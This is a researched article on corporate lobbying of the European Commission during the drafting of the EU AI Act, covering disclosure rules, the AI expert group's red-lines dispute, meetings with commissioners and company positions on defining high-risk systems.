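# Industry lobbying on the EU AI Act while the European Commission was drafting it, 2018–2021

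## How the Commission drafted the AI Act, and what records exist of the lobbying

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of the technology, sets requirements for uses it treats as high-risk, and leaves most others with light duties or none. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began preparatory work in 2018 and published its draft in April 2021. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. While the Commission was preparing the draft, technology companies and trade associations tried to influence it by sitting on an advisory group, meeting officials in private and answering public consultations.

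### Who writes an EU law

With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, can ask the Commission for a proposal. They can also amend proposals, and both must agree before one becomes law.

The drafting stage therefore matters a great deal to lobbyists. If a company persuades the Commission before publication, its preferred wording is already in the text when negotiations start, and its opponents have to find the votes to remove it, which they sometimes do. The Commission left general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many different uses, out of its 2021 proposal, but within months the Council had added it to the negotiating text (Schyns, 2023, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*).

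Several groups of people inside the Commission had a hand in the draft:

- **DG CNECT**, the department for digital policy, wrote it. A Director-General, Roberto Viola, ran the department. Under him came directors, heads of unit and the policy officers who did most of the daily work.
- **Two commissioners** gave political direction from December 2019. Thierry Breton was responsible for the internal market, and DG CNECT answered to him. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president, coordinated digital policy across the Commission and was also in charge of competition. They presented the proposal together. The early steps, in 2018 and most of 2019, fell under their predecessors.
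- **The cabinets**, which are the commissioners' private offices, followed the file for them. Each has a small staff of political advisers who negotiate with the other cabinets before the commissioners adopt a text as a body.

A lobbyist could approach any of these people. The disclosure rules did not treat them alike.

### From strategy to proposal

The main dates are these:

- **25 April 2018:** the Commission published a communication, a policy paper without legal force, that set out an AI strategy and called for more investment.
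- **June 2018:** it set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, nearly half of them from business.
- **April and June 2019:** the expert group delivered ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment.
- **February 2020:** the Commission published its White Paper, which set out options for regulating AI. A public consultation on it ran until 14 June 2020.
- **Summer 2020:** a shorter feedback round followed, on a brief document that outlined the policy options for a possible law.
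- **Late 2020 to March 2021:** officials completed the impact assessment, which compares the costs and benefits of the options. The Commission's internal review board rejected a first version in December and accepted a revised one in March.
- **April 2021:** the Commission published the proposal.

In 2019 the Commission was still working with voluntary guidelines. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains why it then considered binding rules. Feedback from more than 350 organisations that had tested the expert group's checklist for companies indicated that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Member states had also begun to act separately, and the Commission feared that this would fragment the single market. Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, Denmark was testing a data ethics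 seal, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation according to risk. Any assessment of how far lobbying shaped the draft should take these reasons into account, because the Commission may have wanted some of what companies asked for anyway.

### Some legal terms

A *high-risk system* is an AI system that must meet mandatory requirements before anyone sells or uses it in the EU. A *conformity assessment* is the check that the system meets those requirements before it goes on the market. An independent body can do this check (third-party assessment), or the company can do it itself (self-assessment, which the law calls "internal control").

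The *provider* is the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The *deployer*, called the "user" in the 2021 text, is the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys a program from a software firm and uses it to rank job applications, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Self-assessment is easily confused with letting a provider decide whether its system is high-risk. A provider doing a self-assessment still has to meet every requirement, while one allowed to classify its own system could conclude that the requirements do not apply to it.

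### What the public can see of the lobbying

The answers to the public consultations, which the Commission put online, are the fullest record of the lobbying. They contain, in the companies' own words, the requests each was willing to make in public. They do not show what the same companies said in private, or whether anyone in DG CNECT found the answers persuasive.

The Transparency Register is an EU database in which organisations declare who they are, whom they represent and roughly what they spend on lobbying. The spending figure covers all of an organisation's EU lobbying, so it does not show how much a company spent on the AI Act. Registration was not generally mandatory while the Commission was drafting the Act, and the agreement on a mandatory register dates from May 2021, a month after the proposal. Lobbyists were still under pressure to register, because a 2018 code of conduct allowed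 commissioners and their cabinets to meet only registered lobbyists, according to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081 of 4 December 2024 on transparency measures* (2024).

Lists of meetings are a third source, but an incomplete one. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014 on the publication of information* (2014), in force throughout the drafting, required Directors-General to publish the date and place of each meeting with a lobbyist, the organisation's name and the subject within two weeks. A parallel decision covered commissioners and their cabinets. Neither decision required minutes. The duty for Directors-General applied only to bilateral meetings arranged in advance, so it did not cover sessions of the expert group or chance conversations at conferences.

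Viola therefore had to publish his meetings, but his deputies did not, nor did the directors, heads of unit and policy officers who prepared the text. The duty applied to about 400 people across the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*.

| Officials | Duty to publish lobby meetings, 2018–2021 | Duty since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
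| Commissioners and their cabinets | Yes, without minutes | Yes, with minutes |
| Directors-General | Yes, without minutes | Yes, with minutes |
| Deputy directors-general, directors, heads of unit | No | Yes, with minutes |
| Policy officers and other staff | No | No |

Outsiders had to file an access-to-documents request to learn what people said at a meeting or to find meetings with lower-level officials. A 2001 EU regulation lets any EU citizen or resident ask an institution for documents it holds. The institution may refuse, or black out passages, to protect interests such as privacy, commercial secrets or its own decision-making. Most of the minutes and emails cited in accounts of the AI Act lobbying came from such requests.

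The records vary in quality. An email from a company is good evidence of what the company wanted. Minutes are usually one official's summary and can contain very little detail. When Microsoft's lobbyists spoke to Viola in July 2021, the note, as Schyns quotes it, records a discussion of "the EU and US position on the draft AI regulation" and of the possible impact on start-ups and small firms, but does not give either side's arguments. If nobody took a note, a request for records will produce nothing, even if a meeting took place.

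### How the rules have changed since

In December 2024 the Commission closed much of the gap in its meeting lists by extending its transparency rules to some 1,100 more officials. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082 of 4 December 2024 on transparency measures* requires all managers down to head of unit to meet only registered lobbyists and to publish those meetings. They must also publish minutes with the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions.

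Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, runs a database of these meetings. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, found 5,813 entries for roughly the first four months of the new Commission, against 2,183 for a similar period under the previous one. The difference makes it likely that a large share of DG CNECT's meetings went unrecorded in 2018–2021. The share can't be calculated from these figures, because the database counts a meeting once for every organisation present and the two periods may have differed in other ways. Kergueno cautions that access is not the same as impact on legislation.

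Some gaps remain. The decision exempts submissions that answer a specific Commission request for facts, data or expertise, which companies often supply while a technical law is being prepared. Departments may not publish the names of individual lobbyists who attend meetings. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, welcomed the new rules but wants officials to be able to ask lobbyists again whether they agree to have their names disclosed. The duties began on 1 January 2025, so they do not cover the drafting of the AI Act.

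On the same day in December 2024, the Commission also rewrote its internal rules on access to documents, which critics consider a step backwards. The new rules (European Commission, 2024) list categories of document that officials will presume to be confidential, including opinions of the Commission's Legal Service. To obtain one, an applicant must show an overriding public interest. Officials need not register successive drafts of a legislative proposal or an impact assessment, and unregistered emails are automatically deleted from mailboxes after six months.

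The treatment of drafts is probably the most serious of these changes for anyone studying lobbying on a future law. The best evidence of influence would be versions of a text from before and after a meeting. If nobody has registered the earlier version, it may no longer exist by the time a researcher asks for it.

In *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, Privacy International objects mainly to the list of presumptions. It argues that EU law calls for a decision on each document, and that applicants can hardly rebut a presumption about documents they have not seen. It adds that the list includes procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on online platforms, although no court had recognised a presumption for them. This last point concerns the enforcement of existing laws and has less bearing on how the Commission drafts new ones.

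ClientEarth (2025), an environmental law organisation, asked the EU's General Court in September 2025 to annul the changes. Its main concerns include drafts and legal advice. In October 2026 a group of media outlets and press-freedom organisations called on the Commission to revoke the rules. In their letter, PEN International's *European Union* (2026), they complain of severe delays and of documents so heavily redacted that they convey nothing clear. The European Commission defends the revision as a way to make its policy clearer, more predictable and more consistent, and points out that the rules also provide for publishing more documents without a request.

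Anyone who requests a file from 2020 today must do so under the new rules. Access to documents already released is more secure, because the Commission cannot refuse one applicant a document it has lawfully disclosed to another.

### Corporate Europe Observatory and its figures

Many of the released documents on the AI Act reached the public through Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches and campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group is open about its aims, which are a reason to weigh the documents separately from its interpretations of them. The minutes and emails come from officials and companies, and other people can check them. But the group chooses which passages to quote, and its conclusions can go further than those passages support.

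In a 2023 report published by the group, for example, Schyns acknowledges that secrecy in the Council makes it difficult to establish how the lobbying played out there, but still concludes that it "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". The documents show that companies asked for certain changes, and the Council's text did move in a direction they favoured, but it is an inference that the requests caused the move.

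The report also mainly covers events after April 2021, once the proposal had gone to Parliament and the Council. It discusses the expert group and cites earlier research on the drafting, but most of its new documents and all of its statistics concern the later stages.

By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 lobby meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists. These figures cover meetings with Parliament, so they don't measure lobbying of the Commission while it drafted the Act. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings, and academics, researchers and civil society organisations together accounted for about a quarter. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC, with 18.

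Schyns sets out most of the count's limits. Only the members leading work on a law for their political groups had to report meetings, and some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Assistants, who do much of the drafting in Parliament, did not have to report meetings. All members and their assistants must now publish their meetings, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*. The researchers also searched the meeting records for any mention of AI, so the total may include conversations about AI that were unrelated to the Act.

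Most importantly, the figure measures access to Parliament, not to DG CNECT. The Commission's published lists cannot provide an equivalent figure for 2018–2021 because they leave out everyone in the department below the Director-General.

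## Industry's access to the Commission: the expert group and private meetings, 2018–2021

The expert group left a fuller record than most private meetings because DG CNECT committed to publishing its members' names, agendas and minutes. The department invited applications in March 2018. The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* provided for a group of up to 30 people, with up to 30 more on a reserve list. Viola, as director-general, would appoint them. Members who sat as individuals had to declare their interests and act independently. Companies, trade unions and other organisations could also hold seats, but the call did not require the same of their representatives.

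### Who sat on the group

By June the group was much larger than planned. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) counts 52 experts. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 56, of whom 26 represented business, 21 were academics, six came from civil society and three from public agencies.

By the Commission's count, the expert group had 52 members at the start and 50 at the end. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, explained that people from the reserve list had replaced members who left. He gave the final membership as 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. EUobserver's total is higher, probably because it counted everyone who served at some point.

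Business's share of the expert group varies little with the total used. It is 46% in both EUobserver's count and Breton's, and exactly half in Klöver and Fanta's 2019 count in *No red lines*, which adds three people from lobbying associations to 23 from companies.

Thibault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that the selection was not democratic and that nobody knew the criteria. His confederation got a seat only because one of its member unions gave one up. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC complained that the software company SAP in effect had three voices: its own AI expert, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Breton defended the selection, saying that the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different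 sizes and sectors.

EUobserver also reports that, according to internal documents, the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. Neither EUobserver nor Klöver and Fanta report that companies lobbied for the extra seats. DG CNECT may have had its own reasons for wanting more companies in the group, since the strategy it was carrying out aimed to increase investment in AI.

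### Funding ties

EUobserver found that at least nine of the expert group's academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties, often worth millions of euros, to large technology companies. These institutions included the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft.

Such a tie is weak evidence of how a member behaved. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Vienna university, was one of the members who criticised Google's conduct. Access Now, a digital rights group that also takes money from technology companies, pushed for regulation and outright bans.

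Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, was one of two expert group members with closer links to industry. He headed a research lab that Google and Microsoft funded, and he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while in the group. In 2019 he also joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it.

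Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute, from 2017 to 2020. He was also a senior research fellow at CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which each pay €15,000 a year. He chaired a CEPS task force on AI in which all three companies took part.

Both men denied a conflict of interest. Floridi said funders had no influence on his research or his advice. Renda said Google had played no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his work. He also said he had acted as an independent member of the group.

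Renda later led a CEPS study for the Commission on the effects of the planned regulation. The study supported the impact assessment, so it may have mattered more to the draft than the group's ethics guidelines did. EUobserver reports his role but offers no evidence that Google or any other company influenced the findings.

Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto, who has compared lobbying by technology and tobacco companies, thinks corporate funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind. Academics who are critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for the posts these companies fund, so policymakers may hear the friendlier view more often than its support among researchers justifies.

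Outsiders can't check how the Commission dealt with any of this. Breton said officials had scrutinised the declarations of interests. The Commission refused a request to see the declarations because they contained personal data.

### The dispute over red lines

The best-known complaint about the group concerns its ethics guidelines of April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. They held several workshops and drew up a list. According to Klöver and Fanta, it included:

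- research on autonomous weapons;
- scoring of citizens, as in China;
- automated identification of people by facial recognition;
- AI systems that operate in disguise.

The final guidelines contain no red lines. Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. The published text uses the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

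Only Metzinger describes the ultimatum. Pachl supports part of his account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Two members therefore say that industry pushed for the change, though both had opposed it. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Elsewhere she called the group "very diverse", with members from all types of backgrounds, and a Commission spokesperson also cited its range of expertise and views. In these statements, neither said whether anyone had threatened to leave.

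Companies were not the only ones to make such threats. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, another ethicist in the group, threatened to withdraw unless the section was removed. It was reduced to a footnote.

Threats were effective because members were supposed to adopt the group's reports by consensus, which let a determined minority hold up the text. The rules also allowed a vote by simple majority, but business held half the seats, so the other members could not have outvoted it as long as it stayed united.

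Industry lost some arguments in the expert group. Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the group's text, and other members refused. Despite his objections, Metzinger called the finished guidelines the best document in the world on the subject.

### What became of the red lines

One of the red lines reappeared within three months, in the policy and investment recommendations that the group delivered in June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared the drafting. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, whose founders sat on the group, lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals first and includes a call to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance. Access Now noted that the recommendations asked for stronger limits on biometrics and specific criteria for red lines, but criticised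 them for putting the rapid uptake of AI ahead of precautions. Pachl thought the part on regulation was "rather watered-down".

The April 2021 proposal covered more of Metzinger and Bergmann's list. According to Schyns's summary, the Commission proposed to ban social scoring, manipulative systems and some facial recognition, class other biometric identification as high-risk, and impose transparency duties on chatbots and deepfakes. The draft law therefore addressed three of the list's four subjects, two of them at least partly through bans. Schyns does not list autonomous weapons among the bans.

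Industry members probably kept red lines out of the guidelines, but the guidelines were voluntary, and the Commission later proposed bans in the law. Metzinger had written in a 2019 opinion piece, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, that realistically only the incoming Commission could draw convincing red lines.

The companies may also have gained some time. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. The pause suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws. Metzinger calls the general tactic of debating ethics to postpone or prevent regulation "ethics washing". Any delay was fairly short, however, because the Commission set out options for binding rules in February 2020.

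Companies with seats on the group had a say in its advice, but the Commission could ignore that advice and sometimes did. How much the Commission relied on the group is disputed. The Commission names the White Paper among the initiatives that drew on the group's recommendations. Two ethicists from the group complained in April 2020, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. According to EUobserver, the 2021 proposal used five of the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In a footnote, the Commission dismissed environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act".

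### Meetings with commissioners and officials

Private meetings gave industry more direct access to the people responsible for the draft, but the records of them are much sparser. The table lists meetings before April 2021 that either concerned AI or took place around the time of a decision on it.

| Date | Company | Commission side | What is known of the subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2020 | Microsoft | DG Trade officials | Trade talks, including AI | Short note |
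| 17 January 2020 | Google | DG GROW, the department for industry and the internal market | Not established | Report released |
| 20 January 2020 | Google (Sundar Pichai) | Vestager; Frans Timmermans | "Proportionate" AI regulation | No minutes found; briefings for Timmermans |
| 20 January 2020 | Microsoft (Brad Smith) | Vestager; Věra Jourová; Didier Reynders | Not established | Minutes for Vestager and Reynders; none found for Jourová |
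| 17 February 2020 | Facebook (Mark Zuckerberg) | Jourová; Vestager; Breton | Nothing specific on AI | No minutes found |
| 15 April 2020 | Google | DG CNECT | Not established | Request unanswered |
| 25 January 2021 | Google (Sundar Pichai) | Vestager | Not established | Report released |

At the first of these meetings, Microsoft wanted trade agreements to focus more on AI, including access to data and the compatibility of different countries' rules, according to the European Commission's *Report of meeting with Microsoft* (2020). The note is a few sentences long and does not mention the coming White Paper.

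Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, came to Brussels a month before the White Paper. According to Petitjean's *Industry giants make their voices heard*, Pichai asked Vestager and Timmermans for "proportionate" AI regulation. The official files add almost nothing to this account. Samuel Stolton, a journalist at Euractiv, asked for detailed minutes the day after the visit. The Commission's Secretariat-General sent him 23 files, including emails and meeting requests from Google, but none had a title suggesting minutes of either conversation. In *2020-01-20 Google meeting*, Fanta (2024) later asked the competition department for every document on Vestager's meeting. The department refused the request and attached only two emails about arranging the meeting.

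Duffy (2024, *2020-01-16 Google Meeting*) obtained the briefings that officials had prepared for the Timmermans meeting. One covers AI and climate change, and others cover false news about the climate, automated driving and greener computing. Timmermans was in charge of climate policy, and the briefings' titles suggest that his staff expected to discuss climate rather than rules for AI.

Smith, Microsoft's president, was in Brussels on the same day. Stolton (2020) requested minutes of Smith's meetings with three commissioners, and the Secretariat-General released those for Vestager and Reynders. The files for Jourová include only a reply to the meeting request.

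On 20 January 2020 the CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote to Breton, Vestager and Reynders to oppose a horizontal law, a single set of rules for AI in every sector. Petitjean reports that it recommended targeted intervention instead. Fifteen months later the Commission proposed a horizontal law, against the CCIA's main request, but most of the law's duties applied only to high-risk systems.

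Zuckerberg visited two days before the White Paper came out (Agence Europe, *Mark Zuckerberg's seduction operation in Brussels*). The text was presumably close to final by then, so he had little chance of changing it. Pichai's videoconference with Vestager in January 2021 came at a more useful time, while officials were revising the impact assessment. Fanta obtained the official report of the call (*Meeting Vestager-Pichai on 25 January 2021*, 2023), but the title doesn't indicate what they discussed. Vestager was also responsible for competition cases and two planned laws on online platforms, so Google had many other matters to discuss with her.

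The same problem arises with other entries in her diary. AsktheEU's *Minutes for meetings related to the Digital Services Act / Digital Markets Act* lists meetings with Huawei in February 2020 and with Microsoft again in July. The request concerns the two platform laws, so the list alone is not enough evidence to count these meetings as lobbying on AI.

The largest gap in the public record of meetings is at DG CNECT, the department that wrote the draft. Viola had to publish his meetings, but no list of his meetings on AI before April 2021 appears to be available. None of the 23 files sent to Stolton has a title suggesting a meeting with Viola or with a commissioner's cabinet. In *2020-04-15 Google Meeting*, Duffy asked DG CNECT about a meeting with Google held during the White Paper consultation, and the website hosting the request lists the reply as long overdue. Meetings may still have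 taken place, since Corporate Europe Observatory describes companies pressing the Commission for self-assessment during the drafting.

EUobserver's *Missing* revealed that the Commission had no written account of several meetings between Jourová and technology companies. Jourová said she did not know why there were no minutes and that there should have been. The day after Pichai's visit, Vestager discussed the coming White Paper at *The European AI policy* (2020), a closed-door event that the Brussels think tank Bruegel organised to contribute to her work. Group events like this probably fell outside the duty to publish, which covered bilateral meetings.

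### The facial-recognition moratorium

A leaked draft of the White Paper left open the possibility of a three-to-five-year ban on facial recognition. The final version of 19 February 2020 omitted the ban and promised a public debate on when, if ever, remote biometric identification in public places might be justified. This change might at first appear to have resulted from the January visits.

Only the timing links this change to lobbying, and even that link is doubtful. Petitjean reports that the draft, from December 2019, already described the moratorium as not the preferred option. The Commission was therefore leaning against a ban before Pichai and Smith arrived.

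The two companies also disagreed in public. Reuters' *Google CEO backs temporary ban on facial-recognition technology* (2020) reported that Pichai backed the idea of a ban at a Bruegel conference on 20 January. The Japan Times (2020) reported that Smith compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. If lobbying did influence the decision to drop the moratorium, the result favoured Microsoft's position over Google's. The minutes of Smith's meetings with Vestager and Reynders would be the first place to look for a private request to drop it.

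### Lobbying budgets

Technology companies had the means to use all these routes at once. In *Deep pockets open doors*, Transparency International EU counted 3,363 published high-level lobby meetings on digital issues under the Juncker Commission, which left office in 2019, more than in any other policy area. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the ten companies with the most published meetings.

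*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021) lists the annual lobbying budgets that companies had declared in the Transparency Register by mid-2021. Google declared the most, at €5.75 million, followed by Facebook with about €5.5 million, Microsoft with €5.25 million, Apple with €3.5 million, Huawei with €3 million and Amazon with €2.75 million. The five American companies together spent almost €23 million. The whole tech industry, which the study puts at 612 companies, groups and associations, spent more than €97 million, ahead of pharmaceuticals, fossil fuels and finance. Three quarters of its members had budgets below €200,000.

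Spending by the same five American companies has since risen by more than half, before adjusting for inflation. They spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, now has the largest budget, at more than €10 million.

Only part of this money was spent on the AI Act, which was probably not the companies' most urgent concern in 2020 and 2021. Bank and colleagues count more than 270 meetings with the Commission on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, three quarters of them with industry lobbyists. Most of the meetings targeted Vestager and Breton, the commissioners also responsible for the AI proposal.

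## What companies asked for in the 2020 White Paper consultation: fewer systems classed as high-risk

In their answers to the White Paper consultation, most of the large technology companies and their trade associations accepted the Commission's basic plan to put binding requirements on high-risk systems and leave other AI to existing law. They concentrated on the definition of high-risk, which would determine whether a system had to meet all the relevant requirements or had no new duties at all.

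### The White Paper's test

The European Commission proposed two conditions, both of which a system had to meet, and some exceptions. EPICENTER's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a network of free-market think tanks, summarises them. In order, the questions were:

1. Does the system operate in a listed sector? The law would contain a complete list of sectors where significant risks can be expected. The examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
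2. Is this particular use of the system likely to create significant risks? The answer could depend on the effects on people, such as legal consequences, injury, death, or material or immaterial damage.
3. If the answer to either question is no, is the use one of the exceptions? Recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would count as high-risk in any sector.

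The White Paper gives the example of software that schedules hospital appointments. The software meets the first condition because healthcare would be on the list. As the law firm Clifford Chance (2020) explains, it fails the second because a flaw in appointment scheduling will not normally pose risks serious enough to justify the classification. Scheduling is not one of the exceptions, so the software is not high-risk.

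Software that diagnoses tumours in the same hospital would probably meet both conditions. A program that ranks job applicants for a clothing chain would not meet the first condition, since retail was not among the sample sectors. It would still be high-risk, because recruitment was an exception.

In the Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, officials called the test clear and easy to understand but warned that its simplicity could cause problems in complex cases. They disputed even the hospital example, arguing that a faulty booking system could be life-threatening. The risk would depend largely on whether the software only finds a free slot or also decides which patients can wait.

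Because a system had to meet both conditions, the Commission could make the category smaller by shortening the list of sectors, demanding more evidence of risk or removing the exceptions. Dropping only the sector condition would have made the category larger, since risky uses in every sector would then have counted. This makes some of the companies' requests hard to interpret.

### Requests that would have made the category smaller

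Facebook and DIGITALEUROPE both objected to two phrases in the White Paper, "immaterial damage" and "exceptional circumstances". Facebook's *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020) cited them as examples of the broad, undefined terms and exceptions it urged the Commission to avoid. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) wanted to remove immaterial damage from the definition of risk. It argued that the term could mean anything from economic loss to emotional distress, and that deciding whether such damage had occurred would always be subjective.

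This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the Commission could have addressed it by defining the term. If it had deleted the term instead, the requirements might not have covered a system that caused serious distress but no injury or financial loss.

The exceptions probably mattered more to Facebook than to most companies. Social media was not one of the sectors the White Paper gave as examples, so an exception was the most likely way for a system that ranks posts to be classed as high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE understood the exceptions to include applications that affect consumer rights, which could have covered many online services. It wanted a clause that was not open-ended and a say for industry whenever officials reviewed the list, but it did not ask the Commission to drop the exceptions.

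The White Paper made an exception for remote biometric identification, treating every use of it as high-risk. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, wrote in its completed questionnaire, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that specific requirements should apply only to high-risk applications of the technology.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to consider how likely a harm was as well as how severe it would be. So did the US Chamber of Commerce, according to Razis's (2020) summary of its response. Stolton reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, wanted officials to consider the probability and irreversibility of harm in the worst case. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated policy paper separate from its response to the consultation, takes a similar view.

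The White Paper already referred to risks that were "likely to arise", so considering probability was not new. The practical effect would have depended on how much weight officials gave it. A system that could kill someone, but very rarely, might no longer have been classed as high-risk. Considering whether harm was irreversible, though, could have added some systems to the category.

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted risk assessments to account for the customer's safeguards, such as human oversight, monitoring and staff training. The same program could then be high-risk in one hospital and not in another. Such assessments may well be more accurate, but when a provider puts a product on the market, it often can't know how every customer will use it.

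Companies also asked the Commission to consider the benefits of AI. DIGITALEUROPE wanted assessments to include the downsides of not using it, for example where people would otherwise go on making biased decisions. The US Chamber made a similar point about AI that replaces a human action. Writing for Microsoft, Klynge (2020) asked in *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* that compliance costs not keep AI products off the market when they would be safer or better than the alternatives.

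The argument is strongest against requirements so expensive that they keep useful systems from patients or customers. It is a weaker reason to change a system's classification, because a system's benefits do not make it less risky. Software that detects cancer earlier can greatly benefit some patients and still harm others by missing their tumours.

### Existing laws and the definition of AI

All the companies and associations wanted the Commission to make more use of existing law. In a 45-page response filed on 28 May 2020, Google said that many regulations were already broad enough to apply to AI. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Google wanted the Commission to fill any gaps with practical rules that built on existing legislation. In its own summary, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, Google said that high-risk uses not obviously covered by existing regulations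 would probably be rare.

DIGITALEUROPE gave the most specific version of this request. It wanted regulators to classify AI under a sector's existing risk classification system where there was one, as in healthcare under the Medical Devices Regulation. Razis reports that the US Chamber wanted a thorough review of all relevant EU and national laws before the Commission wrote any new ones. Microsoft was more open to legislation, preferring existing laws where possible but saying that the EU should adopt new ones where needed.

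Relying on sector laws would not necessarily have meant weaker rules. A medical device would still have had to pass checks before sale, and companies would have avoided satisfying two sets of rules. Recruitment software had no comparable checks before sale, so regulation of such uses would have depended more on general rules on discrimination and data protection.

Rappler reported that Google also considered the White Paper's definition of AI too broad and wanted a narrower one. A narrower definition could have reduced the number of high-risk systems even if the high-risk test stayed the same, because software outside the definition could not be classed as high-risk AI.

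BEUC (2020) also criticised the White Paper's description of AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, which it said could fit almost any software ever written. But BEUC feared that companies would exploit the vagueness by arguing that their products were not AI. Both BEUC and DIGITALEUROPE recommended the expert group's more detailed definition, although BEUC also wanted the law to cover algorithmic decision-making more generally.

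### Requests for a clearer definition, and where companies disagreed

Some requests would have made the law easier to apply without necessarily reducing the number of systems it covered. Facebook asked the Commission to name the high-risk sectors and subsectors precisely. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a transparent, evidence-based procedure for changing any list of high-risk uses, and a transition period after each change. It also pointed out that the White Paper's test was partly circular, because it defined a high-risk use as one in which significant risks were likely to arise.

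Microsoft wanted the law to specify which duties fell on developers, deployers and other users. It also wanted separate rules for risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights. Engineers can often test whether a machine is likely to injure someone, but whether a recruitment program treats applicants fairly is partly a legal question. Separate rules would change what the law required more than which systems it covered.

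Other requests did not necessarily call for a smaller high-risk category. Google wanted a "more carefully nuanced" definition of high-risk, and CCIA (2020) asked for one that was "more nuanced and proportionate". But CCIA also warned that lengthy approval procedures could drive start-ups out of Europe, so it probably wanted fewer systems to face them.

DIGITALEUROPE and AmCham EU asked for both legal certainty and a detailed assessment of context, but did not explain how the Commission should choose when the two conflicted. A fixed list of sectors and uses is predictable, but it will include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Weighing probability, safeguards and benefits case by case should produce fewer such errors, though companies would find it harder to predict the result.

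The clearest disagreement was over sectors. Facebook wanted a more precise list of sectors, while DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep the sector condition but give more weight to the individual use. The US Chamber objected to classifying "entire sectors and applications" as high-risk. This was partly a misreading of the White Paper, whose second condition was meant to exclude harmless uses within a risky sector. AmCham EU said the focus should always be on the specific use, but did not say whether the list of sectors should remain.

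They also differed in how willing they were to accept regulation. The US Chamber wanted the Commission to prioritise investment over an ambitious high-risk framework, and questioned the Commission's evidence that a lack of trust was holding AI back. Klynge, by contrast, wrote that if developers did not voluntarily disclose the limitations and risks of their systems, the law should require them to, "at least for high-risk use cases". Microsoft was therefore open to a transparency duty beyond the high-risk category.

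The table compares the main positions. The entries for Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the US Chamber come from the summaries they published, so their full responses may include requests that the table marks with a dash. CCIA's entries combine its June statement with its September feedback.

| Organisation | Two-part test | Exceptions | Probability of harm | Benefits of AI | Existing laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
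| Google | More nuanced definition | — | Yes, in a separate policy paper | Yes | Extend existing reviews to AI |
| Facebook | Keep, with precise sectors and subsectors | Avoid broad exceptions | — | — | Build on data protection law |
| Microsoft | — | — | — | Yes | Use as far as possible |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Keep, with more weight on use | Keep, but not open-ended | Yes | Yes | Classify under sector law where possible |
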